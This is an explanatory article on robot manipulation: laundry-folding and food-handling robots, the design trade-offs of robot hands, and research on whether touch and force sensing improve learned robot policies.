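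Speed matters more in industrial laundries. A robot from the French startup Gobano recently folded white towels for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. It worked at 68% of a human worker's hourly output, so it did about 12 hours of a person's work. Gobano trained it first on human demonstrations, then in simulation, and finally on data from real shifts. Nikitas (2026) reported in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* that the robot puts difficult towels back on the pile. If the company doesn't count these as failures, the 99.5% figure slightly overstates the robot's reliability.

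Weave says its staff still step in remotely when its robots struggle in a San Francisco laundromat (Physical Intelligence, 2026). In July, the company began taking orders for a home version at $7,999, or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026).

### Food in the laboratory

Slicing is one of the easier kitchen skills for robots. *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026) compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning with two fixed movements, chopping straight down and sawing. The right fixed movement always produced good slices, but the wrong combination of knife and movement did not. Chopping with a serrated knife failed on sweet potatoes, lemons and carrots. People still cut fastest, probably because they could use more force and speed than the robot's limits allowed.

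Peeling is harder, because the blade has to follow a surface the robot has never encountered. A vegetable peeler sets the depth and angle of the cut mechanically, but Lin and colleagues gave their robot a plain knife, so it had to control both itself. The policy used camera images and a force sensor at the wrist to set ten new target positions a second. A spring-like controller of the kind described earlier adjusted the arm 500 times a second, which kept the blade in contact when the target was slightly off.

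After training on only 50 to 200 recorded strokes, the robot peeled cucumbers, apples and potatoes in all ten trials of each. With only ten trials of each, the true success rate could be as low as 72%. A hand-written planner produced two acceptable strokes in ten, and replaying a recorded movement produced none. One expert graded the peels for thickness, smoothness and defects. The team then trained a network to predict those grades and used it to correct the policy, which improved performance by up to 40%.

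The robot also tried cutting produce it had not trained on. The apple policy worked on 90% of pears and the potato policy on 80% of daikon radishes, but the cucumber policy worked on only half of the courgettes, even though cucumbers and courgettes look the most alike of the three pairs. Lin and colleagues suspect that the courgette's firmer skin and softer flesh, which its appearance doesn't reveal, changed the forces on the blade.

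Hu and colleagues tested several steps of sushi-making with a four-fingered robot hand. The hand had to press loose rice into an oval, wrap seaweed around it and set a slice of surf clam on top. Five people and three vision-language models rated photographs of each result. The robot succeeded in 41 of 60 trials with ingredients it had trained on, and in 15 of 40 when the team switched to black rice or salmon.

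The network learned from about eight hours of successful demonstrations and 50 failed ones. During training, it also had to predict what its cameras and fingertip sensors would record over the next second or so. The failed demonstrations helped with this task because the network learned what they led to without learning to copy them. Without the prediction task, success fell to 22 of 60 with familiar ingredients and 4 of 40 with new ones. The hand, sensors and demonstrations were the same, so the difference came largely from how the team used the data.

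A robot that scoops deeper into a bowl of beans collects more but also spills more, and *GRITS* (2025) presents a scooping policy that takes spillage into account. A robot that feeds a disabled person has to decide how to pick up each bite, since a fork that holds raw carrot may break up soft tofu. *SAVOR* (2025) uses vision and touch to learn which technique suits which food.

### Cooking and food machines

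Rivière and Denain found a wider gap in cooking than in any other household job between what robots had been shown doing and the full task. Robots had grilled meat, made an omelette, cooked shrimp in a pan and assembled a peanut butter sandwich. The sandwich took them about 2.5 times as long as it would take a person. The full task was to make a simple sandwich such as a BLT, a pasta dish and a salad, including the peeling and chopping. The robot then had to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each.

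Some of that gap comes from how the tasks were defined. The laundry task excluded anything that needed unbuttoning, let the robot take ten times as long as a person, and didn't require it to learn new ways of folding. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that they set a high bar for cooking, but they also argue that cooking is harder because timing makes some mistakes impossible to undo, kitchens differ enormously, and the worst failures are dangerous. Burning oil, for example, has to be dealt with immediately.

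Commercial machines avoid this difficulty by handling less food. Zippy's robot arms, which a chef with two Michelin stars has used, cook meat on a flat-top griddle and can work with a tilting skillet. Tipping the skillet empties it, so the robot doesn't have to pick up slippery pieces. Stirring has a similar advantage, because a cook can check that 500 bits of onion are browning without knowing where each bit is. People still do the peeling and cutting, where individual pieces matter.

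Some machines can process food without working out its shape. A Thermomix is a heated bowl with a blade in the bottom, and a person tips in the ingredients. Food factories have long used the same principle. A bread slicer, for example, holds the loaf in a channel and pushes it through a row of blades.

This kind of redesign gives up flexibility. A bread slicer can only slice bread, so a restaurant that changes its menu every week would need either a new machine or a cook.

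### Why cloth came first

Cloth is forgiving, and this may be the main reason. Suppose a robot's attempt to grasp a shirt succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the shirt as it was. If the robot notices when it misses, three attempts give it a 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, chance of success. Now suppose that an attempt to skin a ripe tomato succeeds 80% of the time, does nothing 15% of the time and ruins the tomato 5% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the chance of success is

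p/(p + q)

where p is the chance of success on each attempt and q is the chance of ruin. That gives 0.80/0.85, or 94%, however patient the robot is. To reach 99%, it would have to ruin no more than about one attempt in 120. Zhuang's team, Gobano and Sunday all get much of their reliability from retries, and food allows fewer of them.

Differences in data also explain at least part of the gap. Companies chose laundry early because every household has it, and Sunday's robot was pretrained on a large dataset, whereas Hu's team had eight hours of successful demonstrations. Without pretraining, Sunday's robot succeeded only 14% of the time in unfamiliar settings, less than the sushi robot's 37.5% with unfamiliar ingredients. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but these results don't suggest that food policies learn unusually slowly from their data. Some large collections already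 include food work. Generalist AI has recordings of potato peeling and bakery work, and its predictions of how people pack fast food improved with more pretraining, as they did for clothes.

It is less clear from these experiments that better sensing would help. Physical Intelligence's robots fold clothes without force sensors, while the peeling robot had a force sensor and still failed on half the courgettes. Its training may not have included a similar skin, in which case training on a wider range of vegetables would help more than a new sensor.

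A company could test these explanations by training a robot's control policy for handling food on as much varied data as the best laundry robots have had, and counting ruined pieces separately from harmless misses. If the share of ruined pieces kept falling as the data grew, handling food would be a scaling problem that researchers started on late. If the share levelled off, engineers could look at what the robot was sensing just before each piece tore.

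## Robot arms and hands

Physical Intelligence's robots fold shirts with two flat fingers, while Hu's team made sushi with a four-fingered robot hand. A person can do both with the same hands. A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom and, by Newman's count, roughly 17,000 touch sensors under skin that repairs itself. It can carry a suitcase or type a letter, and Shaw (2026), in *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, says it can grasp objects in more than 70 distinct ways.

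Engineers can match some of these properties one at a time. Newman mentions robot hands with as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but none that come close to the human combination. In *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* (2026), the roboticist Chris Paxton says a designer has to balance strength, compactness, precision, price and robustness. Improving one usually makes another worse. A stronger finger needs a bigger motor, which makes the finger heavier, so the wrist and shoulder need bigger motors too. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics told IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*).

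### Where to put the motors

Many of the muscles that move a person's fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons that run through the wrist. Tendon-driven robot hands copy this layout, with motors in the forearm pulling cords, so the motors can be fairly large while the fingers stay thin and light. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendon-driven hand of the same name. Its fingers have hard plastic links and soft joints, so they bend to fit whatever they touch, and the hand can pick up a raspberry without crushing it.

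The drawback is that the cords can stretch or snap. Once a cord has stretched, the motor's position no longer shows exactly where the finger is.

Other makers, including Wuji and Sharpa, put a small motor in each joint. This design needs no cords, and Shaw found his own hand of this type easy to build, modify and simulate. But a motor that fits inside a finger is weak, so it needs a lot of gearing to grip firmly.

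### What gears do to a finger

Electric motors work best at high speeds, where they produce little torque, or turning force. Gears trade speed for torque. Tedrake's course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), give 100:1 as a common ratio. At that ratio, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets up to 100 times the motor's torque.

Gearing also makes the joint harder to push. Someone who moves the finger by hand has to spin the motor's rotor, the part that turns, G times as fast as the joint, where G is the gear ratio. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so the finger behaves as if its inertia, or resistance to being sped up or slowed down, were

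I = I_finger + G²·I_rotor

Northwestern University's *Actuation, Gearing, and Friction* derives the second term, which engineers call reflected inertia. Suppose a finger is 8 centimetres long and weighs 50 grams, spread evenly along its length. Its inertia about the knuckle is then about 1,070 g·cm². A tiny rotor might have an inertia of 0.1 g·cm². With 10:1 gearing it adds 10 g·cm², or about 1%. With 100:1 gearing it adds 1,000 g·cm² and nearly doubles the total, and with 200:1 it adds 4,000 g·cm².

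When the finger with 100:1 gearing moves, nearly half of its kinetic energy is in the rotor. If the finger hits a table, the gear teeth have to stop the rotor, and they may break.

Sim and Ramos point out that most industrial arms stay up when the power goes off because their joints have so much friction. They calculate that friction further increases a robot's apparent inertia, and they consider such joints unsuitable for legs, which have to give way quickly when they touch something.

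High gearing suits a factory arm that repeats one movement. The reflected inertia of the motors is so large that it hardly matters whether the arm is stretched out or folded, so engineers can tune each joint just once. But high gearing causes problems when the arm has to touch things gently.

### Why legs improved before hands

At gear ratios of about 10:1 or less, an outside push can easily turn the motor backwards, and the motor's current is a good measure of the force at the joint. Sangbae Kim's laboratory at MIT used motors geared this way in its Cheetah robots. These motors spread through legged robotics from about 2016, often replacing heavy hydraulics.

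Legs with these motors can withstand a newly trained robot's mistakes on a real floor. The motors are also easier to simulate accurately, because their torque is nearly proportional to their current. Highly geared joints have friction, vibration and play between the gear teeth, all of which are difficult to model. Kim told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning solved much of the walking problem, "but the hardware was the enabler."

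A robot's finger has no room for the wide, powerful motor that fits in its thigh. To keep the same grip with 10:1 gearing instead of 100:1, the finger's motor would have to produce ten times the torque. In the same motor, that would take about ten times the current and produce about a hundred times the heat.

One partial solution is to keep the high gearing, add a part that twists slightly under load, and measure the twist to work out the torque. In the Kuka arm in Tedrake's notes, this part is stiff, at about 5,000 newton-metres per radian. Some other robots use much softer springs, at around 100. If each arm were a metre long and picked up a kilogram, the end would sag by 2 millimetres with the stiff part and 10 centimetres with the soft spring, until the controller corrected it. The soft spring protects the gears better and makes small forces easier to measure, but it makes precise movement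 harder.

Wuji and Sharpa use software instead. When sensors detect a push, the motor moves the finger out of the way. This works well for a steady push, but a sudden knock jolts the gears before the software can react.

### The hands robots use

Most working robots avoid these problems by having no jointed fingers. A suction cup needs only a reasonably smooth surface that doesn't leak air. According to Brooks, online retailers' soft packaging and suction grippers have developed together, so a suction cup is now the quickest way to pick up many parcels. But a suction cup can't turn a door handle or use a knife.

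Parallel-jaw grippers date from the mid-1960s, and one German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties. They are cheap and tough, and Physical Intelligence's robots showed by doing chores that these grippers can do far more than their single degree of freedom suggests. Paxton warns against concluding that robots don't need fingers, because companies rarely release videos of tasks their robots can't do. Two flat jaws can't easily turn an object within their grip or hold something long and thin steady. Many tools are also awkward for them, especially those that need one finger on a trigger while the others hold the handle.

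Three-fingered hands are a compromise between dexterity and durability. Boston Dynamics gave an earlier version of Atlas a three-fingered hand with seven motors and a thumb that swivels to face the fingers in different ways. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, it could do much of what a five-fingered hand can. The company did not copy the human hand. Its robot lifts heavy car parts and sometimes makes mistakes, so the company wanted a hand that would stay intact when the robot hit it on a table or fell over.

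Human-like hands have mostly stayed in laboratories. OpenAI used one from the British company Shadow to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and Tedrake notes that keeping the hand working through long experiments took a lot of effort. According to The Engineer, Shadow's director, Rich Walker, told reporters that robots built for AI research can break apart in use. Many were designed as though collisions would be rare, but a robot that learns by trial and error collides with things constantly.

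Prices vary widely in Paxton's figures. A "driven" degree of freedom has its own motor, and a passive one moves along with another joint or gives way on contact.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Price | Main compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 15 driven, 5 passive | About $600 | Depends on cords |
| RUKA | 6 driven, 15 in all | Under $1,300 | Most joints can't move independently |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | About $1,500 | Few independent movements |
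| LEAP v2 | 8 driven | About $2,000 | Much bigger than a human hand |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 driven | Often over $50,000 | Can cost more than the rest of the robot |

An advanced version of LEAP costs about $3,000 and has 22 degrees of freedom, so joints needn't be expensive. The Sharpa hand fits its joints into a shape close to a human hand's and has about 1,000 touch-sensing points on each fingertip.

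The price of a robot hand is hard to judge without knowing how long the hand will last. A robot that grasps something every ten seconds closes its hand 720,000 times in a working year of 2,000 hours. If an employer will pay $5 an hour for a pair of hands, hands that cost $50,000 each would have to last ten years to cover their price. Hands that cost $600 each would have to last only six weeks, though the robot would stand idle until someone replaced them. For many jobs, then, a cheap hand that is easy to replace could be more useful than an excellent one.

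### The 2026 Atlas hand

Boston Dynamics' newest hand reflects some of this reasoning. It has three fingers and a thumb, with 13 degrees of freedom, nearly twice as many as before. The fingers can spread sideways, which helps with pistol-shaped tools such as drills and welding torches.

Engineers left the little finger off a humanoid robot's hands because it would have added three degrees of freedom, along with more motors, bulk and possible faults. Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) reported that some of them spent a day with their own ring and little fingers strapped so that they couldn't move, to check what they would lose. They decided they could manage without the little finger.

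Boston Dynamics' redesigned Atlas hand has fewer motors than many human-like hands, but they are powerful and sit directly in the joints, with no tendons. The joints can give way on impact, which protects the gears. If one block of motors fails, a technician can replace just that block. The company is working towards making up to 100,000 hands a year, according to KultureGeek's *Boston Dynamics redessine la main d'Atlas pour préparer sa production*.

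In exchange, Boston Dynamics gave up an exact human shape. The hand has four fingers and is somewhat larger and, on average, stronger than a person's. It matches video of people working less closely, since software has to translate five human fingers into four robot ones. Boston Dynamics plans to train the hand partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a human shape matters less. The robot might learn useful movements that a human hand can't make.

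IEEE Spectrum was harsher about hands designed to fit everything into a human shape, calling them fragile, expensive or both, and good only for research and demonstrations for now.

### Tedrake's argument: put a person in control

Russ Tedrake thinks people blame the hardware too readily. He told Quanta that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person controls them remotely, which implies that their failures come mostly from the policy, the software that otherwise controls them.

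Good examples support his view. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people controlling them, at a time when their software could not have done the job. A person controlling the new Atlas hand used it to hold a drill, pull the trigger and change the bit. As early as 2016, researchers at the University of Washington had a hand with 3D-printed bones, string tendons and rubber soft tissue. UW CSE (2016) reported that people controlling it remotely could move an object within the hand in complicated ways without feeling any force. The researchers attributed this to how closely its joints matched a person's.

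Even Boston Dynamics seems to agree to some extent. The notes to Koetsier's *Boston Dynamics*, an interview with Rodriguez, describe AI as the main bottleneck for humanoids. Rodriguez also called hands a ruthless trade-off, but the two views are compatible if a hand built with those compromises is still good enough for many jobs.

Teleoperated demonstrations show only that someone managed the task, often slowly. Physical Intelligence's demonstrations of turning a sock inside out took nearly three minutes each on average, while doing it with bare hands takes well under half a minute. A policy trained to copy such recordings also learns to move slowly, so the robots are probably slow partly because their human operators were.

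Benjie Holson, whose list of chores Physical Intelligence took on, has noted that robot operators feel no force at the wrist, have no real sense of touch, and struggle to do more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. He guessed from videos that operators could place things to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, since Physical Intelligence's robots learned to put a key in a lock, but his other points still stand.

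When an operator fails at a task or does it slowly, it is hard to tell whether the robot hand is at fault or the operator is getting too little feedback. The woman with numb fingertips in Brooks's film was slow to light a match although her joints and muscles were unaffected. This one example can't establish how much a lack of touch slows other tasks.

A better test would start with a hand-held gripper like Xiaomi's, which lets a person feel forces through the handle and move it with their own arm. If that person can turn a sock inside out quickly, two flat fingers are good enough, and the delay comes from the robot's arm or the remote control. If the person is still slow, the gripper is probably the cause. Engineers could then repeat the task through the robot, with and without force feedback, to separate the effect of the arm from the effect of not feeling forces.

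Hardware clearly causes some failures, such as the two chores on Holson's list that Physical Intelligence ruled out for its robot. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that lets a person control a humanoid's whole body. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when it crouched, and it then had to pause, which even a skilled operator could do little to prevent.

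Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, has the same trouble. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI said that a year or two ago it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before resting for half an hour or more. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of rest, so it is idle 40% to 67% of the time. Unitree builds its robots cheaply, so better parts may fix this. A short demonstration with a person in control would not have revealed the problem.

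Tedrake's argument is therefore strong for any task that an operator has completed at a useful speed, but much weaker as a claim about robot hardware in general.

### Which limits need an invention

Making robot hands cheaper mostly requires engineering and larger production runs. Paxton expects good, dexterous hands for a few thousand dollars within five years. That is optimistic, but just about consistent even with Brooks's estimate for dexterous hands. A $600 hand that can hold a raspberry is decent evidence that the parts can be cheap, though it doesn't show that the hand would last a year in a kitchen.

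Durability is probably also an engineering problem. Robot skin doesn't grow back, but it doesn't need to if a worker can replace the covering or a finger in a few minutes. Tougher cords and gears that yield on impact would make repairs less frequent. A covering full of touch sensors costs more to replace.

A robot hand is most likely to need a new kind of actuator, the part that produces movement, if it must match a human hand in strength, speed, gentleness and size at once. Small motors need high gearing to be strong, which makes them stiff and hard to push. Tendons let the motors sit outside the fingers, but the tendons wear. Daxo Robotics is trying to avoid the problem with soft hands that have no rigid links. These hands can withstand rougher treatment than many ordinary ones but are harder to manufacture.

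Most jobs don't require all of those properties together. The experts Quanta interviewed saw no need for artificial muscles, but they wanted hands that combine power with low inertia and give way easily. A restaurant could accept a robot hand that is a little too big, or one that chops at half speed. Opening a tight jar at the back of a packed fridge would be harder, because the hand has to be both small and strong.

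## Whether robots need touch and force sensing

A person opening a tight jar can feel the lid begin to turn and their fingers begin to slip. Most robots have no sensor for either, and roboticists disagree about how much that matters. If skilled work depends on touch, collecting more recordings from robots that have only cameras will eventually stop helping. If cameras are a good enough substitute, companies can leave out touch sensors, which are delicate and often expensive.

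### Touch in the human hand

The smooth skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, according to research that Brooks cites. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, and Meissner corpuscles detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin, and Pacinian corpuscles detect more distant vibrations. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

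Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman with numb fingertips trying to light a match. She took about 28 seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it, compared with her normal seven. She repeatedly failed to get a match out of the box, couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table, and then fumbled to turn a match the right way round.

The film shows how much touch helps a person, but it's less clear what it implies for robots. The woman had a lifetime of practice with touch and presumably none without it, whereas a robot with only cameras has always worked without touch. But she lost feeling only in her fingertips. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which is more than most robots can do. She also still lit the match, and a fourfold slowdown would be respectable for a robot, since Physical Intelligence's robots are four to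 ten times slower than people at most chores.

### Controlling force

A robot can control how hard it pushes without any touch sensors in its fingers. In the spring-and-damper method described earlier, the force is

F = k(x₀ − x) − bv

Suppose the stiffness k is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy puts the target x₀ one centimetre too deep, inside a ripe peach. Once the arm stops moving, its velocity v is zero, so only the spring term is left. If the peach doesn't give way, the arm presses on it with 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water on a fingertip, and probably bruises it.

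With k at 50, the same mistake produces only half a newton of force. But a soft arm is less accurate, because one newton of friction can stop it 2 centimetres short of its target. The right stiffness therefore depends on the object, and a robot may not be able to judge it from the object's appearance. Quanta Magazine gives the example of an ordinary egg and a solid steel one, which need very different handling.

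Gripping raises a similar problem. Two fingers can hold up an object of weight W only if each squeezes with a force of at least

N = W/(2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram tomato weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5 when the tomato is dry and 0.2 when it is wet, each finger needs 3 newtons for the dry tomato and 7.5 for the wet one. A person can start gently and tighten at the first hint of a slip. A robot that can't detect slip early has to squeeze every tomato with 7.5 newtons or learn to recognise wetness from pictures.

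Moving slowly makes both problems easier. When an arm of mass m moving at speed v hits an object of stiffness k, its kinetic energy goes into compressing the object, and the force peaks at about v√(mk). For a mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the peak is about 2 newtons at 5 centimetres a second and 22 newtons at 50. Moving slowly also leaves more time to spot a problem on camera.

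Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs for intelligent force control. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind gave the example of opening a bottle, where people feel the forces working against them. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT worries that stiff, heavy arms turn small errors into damage. He is training humanoids in simulation to give way when something pushes them, instead of moving between fixed poses.

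*Just Add Force for Delicate Robot Policies* (2024) made the stronger claim that policies trained only on positions, images and language are unsuitable for delicate grasping. For the paper, researchers at the University of Colorado recorded 130 successful grasps of 30 objects and estimated the force from the current in the gripper's motor. The readings were noisy but needed no extra hardware, so basic force sensing is cheap if such readings are good enough.

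### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, who was working with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, set a good test of these claims. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he wrote that robots trained from demonstrations lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than a few centimetres. He argued that a robot can fold towels without any of these, because it can pinch and pull the cloth, watch whether its grip is holding, and be a centimetre or two out without spoiling the fold.

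Holson chose 15 chores that he thought would require something new, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. He thought spreading peanut butter and wiping a window would need force feedback, while turning a sock inside out and using a key would need a hand with many fingers. He expected the easiest tasks to be solved within a month or two and the hardest to take a year or more. He thought hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away.

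Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the chores described earlier within four months, using cameras and two-fingered grippers. They failed about half the time but completed 72% of a task on average, according to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, which never succeeded and completed 9% of a task on average. Neither version had touch sensors, so the improvement came from broad robot pretraining.

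*Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts," about the abilities he had thought necessary. He told Scientific American that home robots were at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. But he still considers it an open question whether cameras are enough. Asked how a robot could find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knows yet.

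The result is strong evidence that useful chores need less touch than experts believed, but weaker evidence that robots can do without the abilities the chores were meant to test, because the robots sometimes avoided needing them. In Holson's version of the key task, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to find and line up the right key without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up off a table and used its grippers to turn it. Holson still lists a one-handed version as unclaimed. His rules also gave robots ten times as long as he took, so they could avoid many force problems by moving slowly.

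The robot's hardware kept it from completing two gold-medal tasks as set. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules forbade. Scientific American credits the company with 11 tasks and Understanding AI with 10, probably because they counted the orange task differently.

A different robot may since have peeled an orange without a tool. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported in April that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had done it with robot hands. The peeling took 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot with its tool, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*. Xingdong Era's robot also turned a sock inside out after training on 120 examples instead of 176.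 These records are for single runs, so they are weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

### Holson's harder list

In January 2026, Holson published 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include separating an egg yolk using the shell, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar, putting a cover on a duvet and sorting a hand of cards without showing them to an opponent. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Figure's humanoids have made beds in people's homes, which is close to one of the bronze tasks, but Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

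The lack of solutions doesn't show that robots need touch sensing. Companies may not have tried, since the prize is only a medal, and several of the tasks are difficult for other reasons. Cooking and plating an egg takes many steps, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt involves the whole body.

Catching a thrown egg and throwing a yo-yo are more informative, because a robot can't do either slowly. To catch an egg, the hand has to move back with it so that the egg slows gradually. Stopping a 60-gram egg moving at 3 metres a second takes an average force of 2.7 newtons over 10 centimetres, but 27 newtons over 1 centimetre. A robot could in principle time the catch with cameras alone, but it would have little chance to correct a mistake after contact.

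### The same robot with and without touch

Amazon already uses a robot with force sensing, called Vulcan, to store products in partly full fabric bins. Vulcan, unveiled in May 2025, has sensors that measure how hard it pushes as it slides other items aside to make room. Amazon said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses at roughly the speed of its employees. Touch is therefore commercially useful, but Vulcan also has cameras and purpose-built tools, so it is unclear how much touch contributes to its success.

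*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative comparison, which held everything else constant. At the Toyota Research Institute, the team fitted cheap pads to the inside of a robot's two fingers. Each pad is a grid of 32 by 16 points whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. The team trained a small policy on about 200 demonstrations of each task, with and without readings from the pads. On three tasks, they also tried it with and without the robot's wrist camera. Two other cameras stayed on throughout.

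| Task | No wrist camera, no touch | No wrist camera, touch | Wrist camera, no touch | Wrist camera, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a block in a box | – | – | 60% | 60% |
| Putting a sponge in a box | – | – | 76% | 88% |
| Putting a block in a tight space | – | – | 50% | 63% |
| Pushing a straw through a lid | – | – | 43% | 65% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
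| Plugging in a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

Touch sensing made little or no difference when the robot only had to put something in a box, and the differences on the first three tasks could easily be due to chance. It helped much more when the fingers were out of sight or had to keep pressing on something. The opaque bag task is close to Brooks's example of finding an object in a bag by feel. On that task, touch sensing raised the success rate from 22% to 82% when the robot had no wrist camera.

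The wrist camera provided much of the same information as touch. Adding it reduced the benefit of touch on the last three tasks from 32–60 percentage points to 17–22. This supports Holson's explanation that a camera close to the fingers lets a robot judge forces from how things squash. The camera and touch together sometimes did slightly worse than touch alone, but each result on these tasks came from 60 attempts, so the small drops may be noise.

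When the whiteboard-wiping robot had a wrist camera, touch mainly helped it pick up the eraser, which is surprising because wiping seems like a test of steady pressure. It picked up the eraser in 42 of 60 attempts with touch and 31 without. Once it was holding the eraser, it finished the job more than 90% of the time with or without touch.

Yang's team used one robot and one type of sensor, and trained each policy only once, so another run could change these figures. The policies also lacked the broad robot pretraining that helped Physical Intelligence so much. Even with touch and a wrist camera, the robot got the plug in only half the time.

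Weight is a clearer case of information that pictures leave out. In *TacO* (2026), a comparison of several touch sensors, robots had to pick up light and heavy objects that the cameras couldn't tell apart. Policies with only cameras tended to close the gripper to an average width, while policies with touch learned a different width for each object. But robots with one of the sensors were worse at picking things up than robots with cameras alone. Every sensor helped with inserting a plug, and a contact microphone, which senses vibrations through the fingers, was among the best. Without touch, robots typically put the plug in the wrong place, pushed lightly and let go.

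### Why adding a sensor may not help

Engineers have often added touch to a policy and found that it hardly changed anything. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TacInno*, offer an explanation. Their sensor is a soft gel pad whose deformation a small camera records from behind. Most of that deformation is predictable. When the gripper closes on a can, the gel squashes, and a network that knows the gripper is closing learns little from being told so again. They split the change in the touch reading, ΔX, into two parts:

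ΔX = E[ΔX | X, o, a] + ν

The first part is the change a program would predict from the current touch reading X, the camera images o and the robot's movements a. The second part, ν, is the rest of the change, called the surprise. Across six simulated tasks, surprise made up 37% of the change on average, so cameras and movements accounted for nearly two-thirds. When a robot lifted a can, the surprise peaked just before contact and when the can began to slip. It disappeared once the cameras could show the can moving. Touch therefore gives an early warning, which is more useful to a fast robot than to a slow one.

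Li's team trained a network to compress the surprise into a 16-bit code. They then trained a VLA to predict that code as well as the right movement, which pushed it to pay attention to the useful part of the touch signal. The VLA was based on π0.5, an older pretrained model from Physical Intelligence. On a real robot, each version made 50 attempts at each of four tasks:

| Task | No touch | Touch, ordinary training | Touch, trained to predict surprise |
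|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a board | 62% | 62% | 88% |
| Inserting a plug | 14% | 22% | 38% |
| Standing a can upright | 52% | 50% | 74% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 78% | 56% | 82% |
| Average | 51.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |

The sensor did not help on average with ordinary training, but with the new training target it added 19 points to a policy that already had robot pretraining. The team used only 45 demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence would probably have collected more, which might have narrowed the gap.

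Brooks argues that touch lacks a good front end, but Li's network learned something like a front end from the same few demonstrations, without decades of work on transmitting touch between people. This approach worked for one kind of sensor on a handful of tasks and may not extend to a whole hand, but it suggests that a front end for touch need not be invented separately.

Other results also depend on how engineers use the sensor. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), adding touch readings to the policy's other inputs raised average success from 58.75% to 68.75%. Connecting them through cross-attention, which lets the network pick out the readings relevant to the images and instruction, raised it to 80%, a further gain about as large as the first. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a policy with only cameras averaged 26% over five tasks,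 and one with touch averaged 42%. Also training the policy to predict future touch readings raised the average to 70%.

A policy without touch can also outperform a weaker policy that has it. *TacPAC* (2026) reports that π0.5, using only cameras, succeeded in 36% of attempts at five contact tasks, compared with 22% for an earlier policy that had touch. The TacPAC policy, which predicts contact and corrects its movements as they happen, succeeded in 64% of attempts with touch and 22% without.

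Touch sensing sometimes makes robots perform worse. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), policies with touch did worse than the same policies without it on one task, partly because they reacted to misleading signals and stopped too early. When robots threaded a nut onto a screw, the back of a finger kept hitting the object. A human hand has feeling on every side, but the sensor covered only the inner fingertip and couldn't detect the collisions. For two other tasks, the sensor was too bulky and covered too little of the finger to be used.

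### Touch sensors that stay in the laboratory

A robot might benefit from touch during training and then work without it. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains a policy with touch data but runs it with cameras alone. The policy averaged 77.5% on four simulated tasks, including 85% at lifting a can. Changing the lighting did not change the average, but altering the camera lowered it by 19 points.

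Li's experiments also suggest that training with touch may help a robot that later works without it. One of the rival policies, which had extensive earlier training with touch, lifted the simulated can 94% of the time. When the team replaced its touch readings with those of an empty gripper, it still succeeded about 80% of the time. The version of π0.5 that had never had touch succeeded 25% of the time. The two policies differ in other ways, so touch data may not explain the whole gap. If the benefit carries over to real robots, a company could put delicate sensors on a few machines that collect data and sell thousands without them.

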